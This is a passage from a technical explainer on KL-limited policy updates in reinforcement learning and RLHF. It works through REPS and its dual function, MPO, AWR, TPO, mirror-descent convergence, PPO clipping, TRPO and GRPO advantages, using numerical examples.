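The optimal policy $\pi^*$ does not account for uncertainty in the reward model. Two responses with equal scores and equal reference probabilities get equal weight, even if the reward model has seen many examples like one of them and none like the other. Averaging the likelihood $e^{r/\beta}$ over possible rewards would be worse, because it would favour the responses whose rewards are most uncertain. If the reward is normally distributed with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ exceeds $e^{\bar r/\beta}$ by a factor of $e^{s^2/(2\beta^2)}$, which grows with $s$.

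## How REPS solves a KL-limited policy update exactly

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the policy that training should reach. A real run approaches it through many updates, each using only a batch of samples from the current policy. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), a method from robot learning, applies the same exponential reweighting to a single update. It replaces the reference policy with the policy that produced the data, and the KL penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence.

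### Why REPS limits each update

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, argue that policy updates often lose information. An agent that switches to the best action in its latest batch improves quickly but may settle on a poor policy, because it also stops visiting states where it happened to try only bad actions. Van Hoof, Neumann and Peters, in *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss*, add that the agent keeps what it learned from older samples only in its current policy, so an update that fits the new batch too closely erases that knowledge.

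REPS therefore limits how far the data from the new policy may differ from the data already collected. Let $q(s,a)$ be the share of samples with state $s$ and action $a$, and $p(s,a)$ the share that the new policy would produce. REPS solves

$$\max_p \; \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le \varepsilon$$

The shares must sum to one and be stationary, meaning that in the long run, the share of time spent in a state equals the share of transitions that lead into it. An agent chooses its actions, but the environment determines how often they lead to each state. Without the stationarity constraint, the solution could put most of its weight on a rewarding state that no policy can stay in.

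One constraint per state is too many for a large problem. REPS instead describes each state by a few features $\phi(s)$, such as a robot's position and speed, and requires only that their averages be the same before and after a transition. Peters and colleagues note that this often speeds up learning, but the solution becomes approximate and depends heavily on the choice of features.

### The solution and its dual function

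The derivation follows the same steps as the one for $\pi^*$. Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the KL limit, $\lambda$ to the sum of the shares and a vector $\theta$ to the feature constraints, and write $V(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\Big(\delta(s,a) - \eta \log \frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} - \lambda\Big) + \eta\varepsilon + \lambda$$

$$\delta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - V(s)$$

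where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The quantity $\delta$ is the Bellman error, the amount by which the reward plus the value of the next state exceeds the value of the current one. REPS needs no separate definition of a value function, because $V$ arises as the multiplier on the stationarity constraint.

Setting the derivative with respect to $p(s,a)$ to zero gives

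$$p(s,a) = \frac{q(s,a)\, e^{\delta(s,a)/\eta}}{\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\delta/\eta}\big]}$$

The new policy is $p(s,a)$ divided by its sum over actions. It is a Boltzmann-optimal policy with the data distribution as the anchor and the Bellman error as the reward.

The temperature $\eta$ and the value function $V$ are still unknown. Substituting the solution into the Lagrangian leaves a function of these two alone, called the dual function:

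$$g(\eta, V) = \eta\varepsilon + \eta \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\delta/\eta}\big]$$

REPS finds $\eta$ and $\theta$ by minimising $g$. The derivative with respect to $\eta$ is $\varepsilon - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, so at the minimum the KL divergence equals $\varepsilon$. The derivative with respect to $\theta$ is the average change in the features over one transition, which must be zero for the constraint to hold. Since $g$ is convex and its expectation is an average over the samples, a standard optimiser can minimise it.

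The published derivatives contain errors, so they are worth checking before use. The 2010 formula for the $\eta$-derivative has a wrong power of $\eta$, which Peters, Mülling and Altun corrected in a 2012 reprint of *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. The sample-based version still lacks a factor of $1/N$ inside its logarithm.

Peters and colleagues tested REPS on small problems designed to make learners settle for small, early rewards. In one, the agent can collect a reward of 2 at any time by returning to the start, or take four unrewarded steps to a state that pays 10 per step. Averaged over 150 runs, REPS outperformed two carefully tuned policy-gradient methods. It did less well at choosing among prepared strokes for a simulated table-tennis robot, where a successful hit earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. From a starting policy that succeeded 24% of the time, REPS could stall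 at 39%, while a better starting policy led to success rates of up to 59%. A KL limit slows the rate at which the policy rules out actions, but reweighting can't add good actions that the starting policy hardly ever tries.

### One prompt and one response

If a whole response counts as one action, there is no next state, and the stationarity constraint disappears. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, set out this form of REPS to compare it with their own policy-gradient method. In their setting, the single action is the choice of a robot's controller settings before a movement begins. For a single prompt it becomes

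$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[e^{r/\eta}\big]}, \qquad g(\eta) = \eta\varepsilon + \eta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[e^{r/\eta}\big]$$

Take the four responses from the earlier example, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 under the sampling policy and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 4. With a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.215$ nats, three trial temperatures give these values:

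| $\eta$ | Mean reward of reweighted policy | KL from sampling policy | Dual $g(\eta)$ | Slope $\varepsilon - \mathrm{KL}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 1.067 | 1.85 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 0.215 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.043 | 1.81 | 0.17 |

The minimum is at $\eta \approx 2$, so this update produces the same policy as a penalty with $\beta = 2$. The dual is never below the highest mean reward the KL limit allows, and the two are equal at the minimum.

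The temperature $\eta$ depends on the rewards in the batch. If all rewards double, $\eta$ doubles too. If a batch of ten contains the first response five times, the second three times, the third twice and the fourth not at all, the rewards vary less, so the solver lowers $\eta$ to about 1.24 to reach the KL limit.

In some batches, the update can maximise expected reward without using the whole KL allowance. If seven of eight responses pass a checker, spreading all the weight evenly over those seven uses only $\log(8/7) \approx 0.13$ nats. This is below a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.215$, so the dual has its minimum at $\eta = 0$. The same happens if all eight responses earn the same reward. An implementation therefore needs a lower bound on $\eta$ or a rule for skipping such batches.

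With several prompts, the optimisation must also hold the prompt frequencies fixed, because the policy does not choose its prompts. Maximising over $p(x,y)$ without this constraint would shift weight towards easy prompts. With $\eta = 2$, a prompt whose responses all score 2 points higher than those of another would get 2.7 times the total weight, although this difference does not show which response to a prompt is better. The constraint adds a multiplier $V(x)$ for each prompt, and solving for it gives $V(x) = \eta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}[e^{r/\eta}]$. The dual becomes $\eta\varepsilon$ plus the average of $V(x)$ over the prompts. The whole batch therefore shares one temperature, and the limit applies to the average KL.

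### Fitting a policy to the weighted samples

The reweighting gives new probabilities only for responses in the batch. To respond to other prompts, the network's weights must change, so REPS has a second stage that fits a parametric policy $\pi_\theta$ to the reweighted samples. It minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{new}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\eta} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

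for one prompt. This is weighted maximum likelihood, or supervised fine-tuning in which each sampled response counts in proportion to $e^{r/\eta}$. The factor $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ doesn't appear in the weights because the samples already come from that policy. With several prompts, the weights for each prompt must also be divided by its normalising constant.

The first stage is exact, but the second introduces three kinds of error. One comes from the direction of the KL. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) describes how a forward-KL fit averages over modes that the model cannot represent together, while a reverse-KL fit ignores some of them. Suppose the target gives the two-token responses AA and BB half the probability each, but the policy must choose its two tokens independently. Weighted maximum likelihood makes each token A half the time, so half of the output is AB or BA, which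 the target never produces. A reverse-KL fit produces either only AA or only BB. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) draws the same contrast between PPO with a KL penalty, which it interprets as a reverse-KL fit, and a relative of REPS that uses the forward KL. A language model can avoid this failure by making its second token depend on the first, but it may still have to compromise between prompts because they share the same weights.

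Sampling error is harder to avoid. Nass and colleagues warn that running the fit to convergence on a finite sample leads to overfitting. In the example, ten draws usually miss the fourth response, which is the best one. A flexible model fitted to convergence on such a batch would give that response almost no probability, causing the loss of information that REPS was meant to prevent. The fitting step also doesn't enforce the original limit of $\varepsilon$ nats.

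Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, commonly defined as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 draws from the example's sampling policy, it is about 61 at $\eta = 2$, 17 at $\eta = 1$ and 6 at $\eta = 0.5$. This drop shows why Peters and colleagues say that $\varepsilon$ should depend on the number of samples and that a very large value can destroy the policy.

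Noisy rewards cause a different problem, because exponential weighting favours lucky outcomes, as in the earlier tool-call example. Nass and colleagues describe REPS as risk-seeking for this reason. If a judge scored the same response differently on different occasions, the weights would favour the responses whose scores vary most.

### MPO, AWR and a version for language models

Later methods keep the two stages but change how they estimate the rewards or carry out the fit. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) reweights the current policy by $e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$, where $Q$ is a learned estimate of the total reward that follows an action. MPO finds $\eta$ from a dual like the several-prompt one above. It keeps the distribution of states from the data, so it needs no stationarity constraint. It can also score many actions in a state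 without trying them in the environment, which makes the estimates less noisy.

In the fitting stage, MPO also limits the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, to reduce overfitting to the samples. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that MPO often solved simulated control tasks with about a tenth of the data that the best existing methods needed.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR; Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) starts from a similar KL-limited problem but is simpler, using a fixed temperature instead of solving a dual. It weights each action by $e^{A(s,a)/\eta}$, where the advantage $A$ is the observed return minus the average return from that state. Peng and colleagues found this subtraction crucial. AWR omits each state's normalising constant, so without the subtraction, states with high returns would dominate the fit. They also cap the weights, because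 a few very large ones can make the gradients explode. AWR reuses data from earlier policies, so its anchor is a mixture of them and changes more slowly than the latest policy.

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, adapts the scheme to language models. The method, TPO, samples $K$ responses to a prompt, rescales their rewards to mean zero and standard deviation one, and calls the results $u_i$. With $p_i^{\mathrm{old}}$ as the old policy's probability for response $i$, normalised over the $K$ samples, the target is

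$$q_i \propto p_i^{\mathrm{old}}\, e^{u_i/\eta}$$

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the current policy's probabilities, both normalised over the sampled responses. The loss therefore depends only on the sampled responses' probabilities relative to one another, and does not directly push the policy to move probability away from responses outside the batch. The gradient with respect to each response's log-probability is its current normalised probability minus its target, so it is zero when the two match.

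TPO has no dual to solve. It rescales the rewards so that it can use a fixed $\eta = 1$ for all prompts, but the size of the step still depends on the group. The update multiplies a correct response's odds against each wrong one by about 21 if one of eight responses is correct, and by 7.4 if four are.

One of Kaddour's experiments removed the anchor, meaning the old policy's probabilities, from the target. A small transformer had to reverse strings of ten binary tokens and was rewarded only when the whole string was right. It made mistakes in 7.4% of strings with the full method and in more than 99% without the anchor. This may be because the anchor keeps the policy unchanged when all eight attempts fail. Every $u_i$ is then zero, so the anchored target equals the old policy. Without the anchor, the target is uniform, and the update pushes the eight wrong answers towards equal probability.

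### Repeated updates lose the original anchor

A run repeats the update, and each time the new policy becomes the next anchor. If the rewards stay fixed and every update is exact, the exponentials multiply, so after $k$ updates at temperature $\eta$

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)/\eta}$$

when the run starts from the reference. This is the Boltzmann-optimal policy for $\beta = \eta/k$. Two updates at $\eta = 2$ give the same policy as a single one at $\eta = 1$, and four give the same policy as one at $\eta = 0.5$. If the temperature changes between updates, the values of $1/\eta$ add up.

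The total KL from the reference grows faster than the sum of the steps. In the example, the first update at $\eta = 2$ moves the policy by 0.21 nats and the second by 0.29, but the final policy is 1.07 nats from the reference. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, $k$ equal updates of $\kappa$ nats each put the policy $k^2\kappa$ nats from the reference. A hundred updates of 0.001 nats would then produce a KL of 10 nats rather than 0.1.

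With a fixed limit of 0.215 nats per update, the probability of the best response in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.21, 0.48, 0.79 and then above 0.99 over four updates. The fifth update can put all the probability on that response without reaching the limit. With a penalty of $\beta = 2$ towards the fixed reference, the probability would stay at 0.21 however long training lasted.

Van Hoof and colleagues describe this drift towards a deterministic, reward-maximising policy as typical of learning with REPS, and Levine makes the same point about KL-limited policy search in general. Although each update solves a problem with an entropy term, repeated updates can lead to the policy that maximises reward alone. This is desirable for a robot whose reward measures success directly. With a learned reward model, however, a per-update limit only delays the point at which the policy fully exploits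 the model's errors. RLHF with PPO therefore usually also keeps the policy close to a fixed reference. Replacing that reference during a run, as DeepSeek did, lets the drift resume.

Stopping early also limits the drift. With exact updates, the number of updates has the same effect as $1/\beta$. Real updates are inexact, so this gives only a rough guide to when to stop.

### Mirror descent and convergence

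Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) show in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that REPS is mirror descent on the distribution over states and actions. Mirror descent improves an objective in steps, each of which maximises the objective minus a penalty for distance from the current point. When the points are probability distributions and the distance is the KL divergence, each step multiplies the current probabilities by an exponential. REPS differs only in limiting the KL divergence instead of penalising it, which changes the step size. Earlier convergence results for mirror descent therefore imply that exact REPS reaches the optimal policy.

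For one prompt, a short argument gives the rate. Since $\pi_k$ is optimal for $\beta = \eta/k$, its penalised objective is at least as high as that of a policy that always gives the best response $y_{\max}$. It follows that

$$r_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}[r(x,y)] \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{k} \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\max} \mid x)}$$

In the example with $\eta = 2$, the mean reward after 100 updates is within 0.06 of the maximum. This bound assumes exact updates, which raise the probability of every good response, including those that have never been sampled. Reweighting a finite batch cannot raise the probability of unsampled good responses, so a one-in-a-million response may be harder to reach than the bound's logarithmic dependence on the reference probability suggests.

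Neu and colleagues also study a KL that compares only the policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. They prove that mirror descent works with this distance too. They also show that an exact version of trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, multiplies the old policy by an exponential of the advantages. This is the same update as in an older algorithm known to converge to the optimal policy, so exact TRPO converges to it too. Previously, the only known guarantee for TRPO was that no update would make the policy worse.

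In a grid-world experiment with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, Neu and colleagues compared moving anchors with a fixed uniform anchor. At suitable step sizes, the methods with moving anchors sometimes found the path to the largest reward. The method with a fixed anchor and fixed temperature never learned the optimal policy, and they call that combination a bad choice. Their judgement applies when the reward is exactly what the designer wants, whereas in RLHF the fixed anchor is meant to stop the policy from maximising the reward completely.

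These guarantees assume that each REPS problem is solved exactly. Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS*, analyse gradient methods that minimise the dual only approximately. They fix the temperature of a single REPS problem and optimise only the value function. Their bound on the number of steps needed to find a policy within $\alpha$ of the best possible value grows as $1/\alpha^2$ if the transition probabilities are known. If the method has to learn from sampled transitions, the bound grows as $1/\alpha^8$, so halving $\alpha$ multiplies it by 256.

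The sampled case is harder because the Bellman error contains an average over next states inside an exponential, and a single sampled transition gives a biased estimate of that exponential. This difficulty disappears when a whole response is one action, because there is no next state to average over and only $\eta$ remains to be found. The proof also requires every state–action pair to appear in the data with at least some minimum probability. For whole responses that minimum would be tiny, because each prompt has so many possible responses.

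## How PPO approaches the same optimum by gradient steps

REPS first computes a new policy and then fits the network to it. PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, changes the network's weights directly, without first computing a new policy to fit. Its gradient steps raise the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected.

### One PPO iteration

An iteration begins with a batch of prompts. The sampling policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ writes the responses, and the reward model scores each complete response. The program also computes the reference policy's probability for every token, and gives the token at position $t$ the reward

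$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The last token also receives the score $r(x,y)$.

The program then has to decide how much each token contributed. A second network, the critic, estimates $V(s_t)$, the total penalised reward still to come after the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, turn these estimates into advantages. Without discounting of later rewards, which is the usual choice for text, their formula is

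$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

In the earlier two-token example, the reference chooses B with probability 0.2 and then the reward-4 continuation with probability 0.25. Suppose training has doubled both probabilities and left the continuations of A unchanged. Each of the two tokens then has a log-ratio of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. With $\beta = 1$, their rewards are −0.693 and 3.307. A perfect critic would output 1.263 at the start and 2.856 after B, so $\delta$ is 0.900 for the first token and 0.451 for the second. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of B is 0.900, which is its benefit averaged over its continuations. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 1.351, because it also includes the 0.451 from drawing the better continuation.

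Finally, the program takes several gradient steps on the batch, using a clipped objective for the policy and a squared-error loss for the critic. The resulting policy generates the next batch.

### When the clipped objective has no gradient

Let $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the ratio between the policy in training and the sampling policy. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

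$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearer endpoint, and $c$ is typically 0.2. A token's gradient is zero in two cases:

- Its advantage is positive and its ratio is above $1 + c$.
- Its advantage is negative and its ratio is below $1 - c$.

In all other cases the gradient is $\rho_t \hat A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the same as without clipping. In the example, B has a positive advantage and a probability of 0.4 under the sampling policy, so its gradient is zero once its probability exceeds 0.48. If updates for other tokens instead lower B's probability to 0.28, the ratio is 0.7, but the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient raises B's probability again.

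Schulman and colleagues compared variants of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With clipping at $c = 0.2$, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, it averaged −0.39, because repeated steps on the same batch moved the policy too far.

Clipping doesn't strictly bound the ratios. Tomar, Shani and colleagues point out in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) that a clipped token contributes no gradient, but the other tokens in the batch still change the shared weights. Those changes can move the clipped token's ratio further outside the clipping range.

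Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, since every ratio starts at 1. Tomar and colleagues note that a KL penalty towards the sampling policy has no effect on that step either, because its gradient is zero where the two policies coincide. If a run makes only one step per batch, neither clipping nor this penalty provides a trust region, and only the learning rate and other optimiser settings limit the update.

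Even perfectly enforced clipping would only loosely limit the KL over a long response. If the ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 for every token in the vocabulary, the KL at each position could be at most about 0.02 nats. Over 500 positions, this could add up to about 10 nats.

The ratio of one sampled token is also a poor measure of how far the whole distribution has moved. A standard measure is total variation, the amount of probability that an update shifts from some tokens to others. It equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) observes that PPO in effect estimates this average from a single draw. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although less than 0.1% of the probability has moved. Lowering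 a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but the ratio is 0.81, just inside the clipping interval.

### TRPO and the adaptive penalty

PPO simplifies TRPO, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. TRPO limits the KL divergence explicitly. In the notation used here, it solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t \hat A_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

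with both averages over the states in the data. It finds a direction from a linear approximation to the objective and a quadratic one to the KL, then shortens the step until the actual KL is within the limit.

The theory behind TRPO guarantees improvement if the surrogate gain exceeds a penalty on the largest KL in any state. The penalty coefficient is $4 A_{\max} \gamma / (1-\gamma)^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $A_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient is 39,600, which would make the updates tiny. TRPO therefore limits the average KL instead, to 0.01 in the simulated robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues. The robots learned to hop and walk with this limit, but not with a fixed penalty coefficient, even after the researchers had tuned the step size.

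For language models, the guarantee is weaker still. Qi and colleagues derive a version for undiscounted responses of $T$ tokens. It subtracts $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$ from the estimated gain, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest total variation at any position. With 1,000 tokens, rewards between −1 and 1, and $D = 0.001$, the subtracted term is about 2, which is the largest improvement possible, so the bound cannot guarantee any improvement. The theory gives a reason to prefer small updates, but in practice their size is chosen by experiment.

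Schulman and colleagues also tested PPO with a penalty in place of clipping:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t \hat A_t - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

After each batch, the program measures the KL. It halves $\eta$ if the KL is below two thirds of a target, and doubles $\eta$ if the KL is above one and a half times the target. On the robot tasks, the best setting of this adaptive variant scored 0.74 and the best fixed coefficient scored 0.72, both lower than clipping. The PPO paper writes $\eta$ as $\beta$, so a reader can easily confuse it with the coefficient of the RLHF penalty. The PPO penalty applies to distance from the sampling policy, so its reference point resets at every batch.

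### Clipping does not hold the policy near the reference

The clip interval moves with the sampling policy. If every batch raises a token's probability by 20%, the token goes from 0.0005 to 0.5 in 38 batches, though its probability ratio to the sampling policy never exceeds 1.2. Only the $\beta$ term measures the thousandfold change from the reference.

The KL penalty does not prevent a destructive update. With $\beta = 0.001$, an update that increases the KL divergence by 10 nats in a single batch lowers the penalised reward by only 0.01. Clipping limits how fast the policy can approach the optimum that the penalty helps determine. With exact advantages, clipping does not change that optimum, because it is inactive at the start of each batch. The policy therefore stops moving only where the gradient of the penalised objective is zero.

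### The exact update with both anchors

Replacing clipping with a KL penalty makes the comparison with REPS exact. Treat a whole response as one action, and let $\pi_k$ be the policy after $k$ updates. An ideal update from $\pi_k$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

At the maximum, $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \eta \log(\pi/\pi_k)$ has the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

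$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}}\; \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\frac{\eta}{\beta+\eta}}\; e^{\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta+\eta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$, this is the REPS update. With $\eta = 0$, it reaches the Boltzmann-optimal policy in one step. Since $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, the update is also

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}}\; \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\frac{\eta}{\beta+\eta}}$$

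Each new policy is a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the optimum. If $\pi_k$ equals $\pi^*$, the update leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, each update multiplies the gap between the two policies' log-odds for any pair of responses by $\eta/(\beta+\eta)$. The fixed point depends on $\beta$ but not on $\eta$, which affects only the speed of convergence.

In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the optimal log-odds of the best response against the worst are 4 higher than the reference's, so a run that starts from the reference has a gap of 4. With $\eta = 4$, each update multiplies this gap by 0.8, so it falls to 3.2 after one update, 2.56 after two and 0.43 after ten.

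In *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021) prove geometric convergence for a much wider class of problems, with many states and other convex penalties. For a single-step problem with a KL penalty, their bound on the number of updates matches this factor. They also show that with inexact updates or value estimates, the method converges at the same rate until it reaches an error floor.

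PPO in the InstructGPT style differs from this ideal in one detail that is easy to miss. It computes the penalty when it samples the batch and keeps it fixed during the gradient steps. The reward is then $r - \beta \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the exact update becomes

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\eta}\; \pi_k(y \mid x)^{1-\beta/\eta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

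This version has the same fixed point, but each update multiplies the gap by $1 - \beta/\eta$, which is 0.75 in the example. If $\eta$ is less than $\beta$, the update overshoots the optimum, and if $\eta$ is less than half of $\beta$, successive updates move further from it. A strong penalty therefore needs small policy updates. With the small $\beta$ of most language-model runs, the two versions are nearly identical.

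PPO works with tokens rather than whole responses, and a single token-level update generally differs from the response-level one. The fixed point is the same provided the advantages include the penalty, because every $\delta_t$ is then zero at $\pi^*$. In the two-token example with $\beta = 1$, choosing B has a penalty of 1.31 but raises the value by the same amount, from 1.64 to 2.95.

### Stopping early is equivalent to a larger penalty

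If the run starts from the reference, repeating the two-anchor update gives

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta_k}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{\beta}{1 - \big(\frac{\eta}{\beta+\eta}\big)^k}$$

After $k$ updates, the policy is the Boltzmann-optimal policy for some coefficient $\beta_k$ above $\beta$, so stopping there gives the same policy as training to convergence with $\beta_k$. The table shows the updates for the four-response example with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 4$.

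| Updates | Equivalent $\beta_k$ | Probability of best response | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.09 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.31 | 1.95 | 0.44 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 2.47 | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.52 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.53 | 2.71 | 1.07 | 1.64 |

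The objective levels off before the policy stops changing. Between updates 10 and 20, the objective rises by only 0.01, while the KL divergence grows by almost a quarter.

When $\beta$ is much smaller than $\eta$, the number of updates matters more than the penalty. With $\beta = 0.001$ and $\eta = 4$, halving the gap takes about 2,800 updates. After 400 updates, the policy is the optimum for a coefficient of 0.0105. Without the penalty, that coefficient would be $\eta/k = 0.0100$. A run this short would therefore end in almost the same place without the $\beta$ term, and early stopping would provide nearly all of the regularisation. A clipped PPO run has no explicit $\eta$, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. Still, a small $\beta$ in a configuration file does not by itself show that the penalty shaped the final model.

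The equivalence also requires the policy to progress at the same rate on every prompt. If the update size changes over time but is the same for every prompt, the shrinking factors multiply, and a single $\beta_k$ still describes the policy. In a real network, responses to common kinds of prompt may change faster than responses to rare ones. Stopping early then resembles using a different $\beta$ for each kind of prompt. Experiments on reward over-optimisation, described later, test how closely real runs follow the exact case.

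### Where real PPO departs from the exact update

Sampling noise is the most basic difference. As with REPS, a batch that does not include the best response provides no direct evidence for it. This noise decreases near the optimum, because the penalised rewards of all responses to a prompt become nearly equal.

Clipping introduces a bias even if the batch contains the best response. With $c = 0.2$, each of the response's two tokens loses its gradient after its probability increases by 20%, so the response's probability rises only from 0.05 to about 0.072. The exact first update with $\eta = 4$ would raise it to 0.09. Rare tokens reach the limit after a very small change in absolute probability. *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026), part of the documentation of the training library verl, lists the tokens that clipping affected most often in a mathematical reasoning run.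 They were mainly digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", which matter to the reasoning.

One common remedy is to raise only the upper limit, for example to 1.28. Qi and colleagues instead block an update only if the estimated divergence at that position is already too large and the update would push the policy further away. They report more stable training and better results than with ratio clipping. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that their method still applies the same threshold at every position.

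Another problem is that many systems use one program to generate text and another to train, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Qi and colleagues found that the resulting ratios fluctuate strongly for rare tokens. Some ratios can therefore fall outside the clip interval before training has changed the weights.

Whether critic error biases the gradient depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the critic in the two-token example overrates the state after B by 0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of B rises from 0.900 to 1.400. The error is the same for every response that begins with B, so a larger batch doesn't remove it. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's estimate after B cancels out of the first token's advantage, and the critic acts only as a baseline, a quantity subtracted from the return. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) gives the standard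 proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the chosen token. However, the advantages are noisier with $\lambda = 1$, because each one includes the random variation in everything sampled after its token.

Finally, PPO is limited to policies the network can represent. At best, it reaches the reverse-KL projection of $\pi^*$ described earlier, but gradient steps may stop at a worse stationary point.

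These departures make it hard to attribute a result to the algorithm alone. In robot-control experiments, Tomar and colleagues found that most of PPO's improvement came from implementation details such as learning-rate schedules, normalised rewards and the advantage estimator. TRPO consistently outperformed PPO in their comparison, with or without those details.

### GRPO replaces the critic with a group average

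A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so training one takes a lot of memory and computation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO samples $G$ responses to each prompt from the old policy and computes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

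Every token in response $i$ receives this advantage. If one of eight responses is correct, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the correct response has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero, and implementations treat the advantages as zero.

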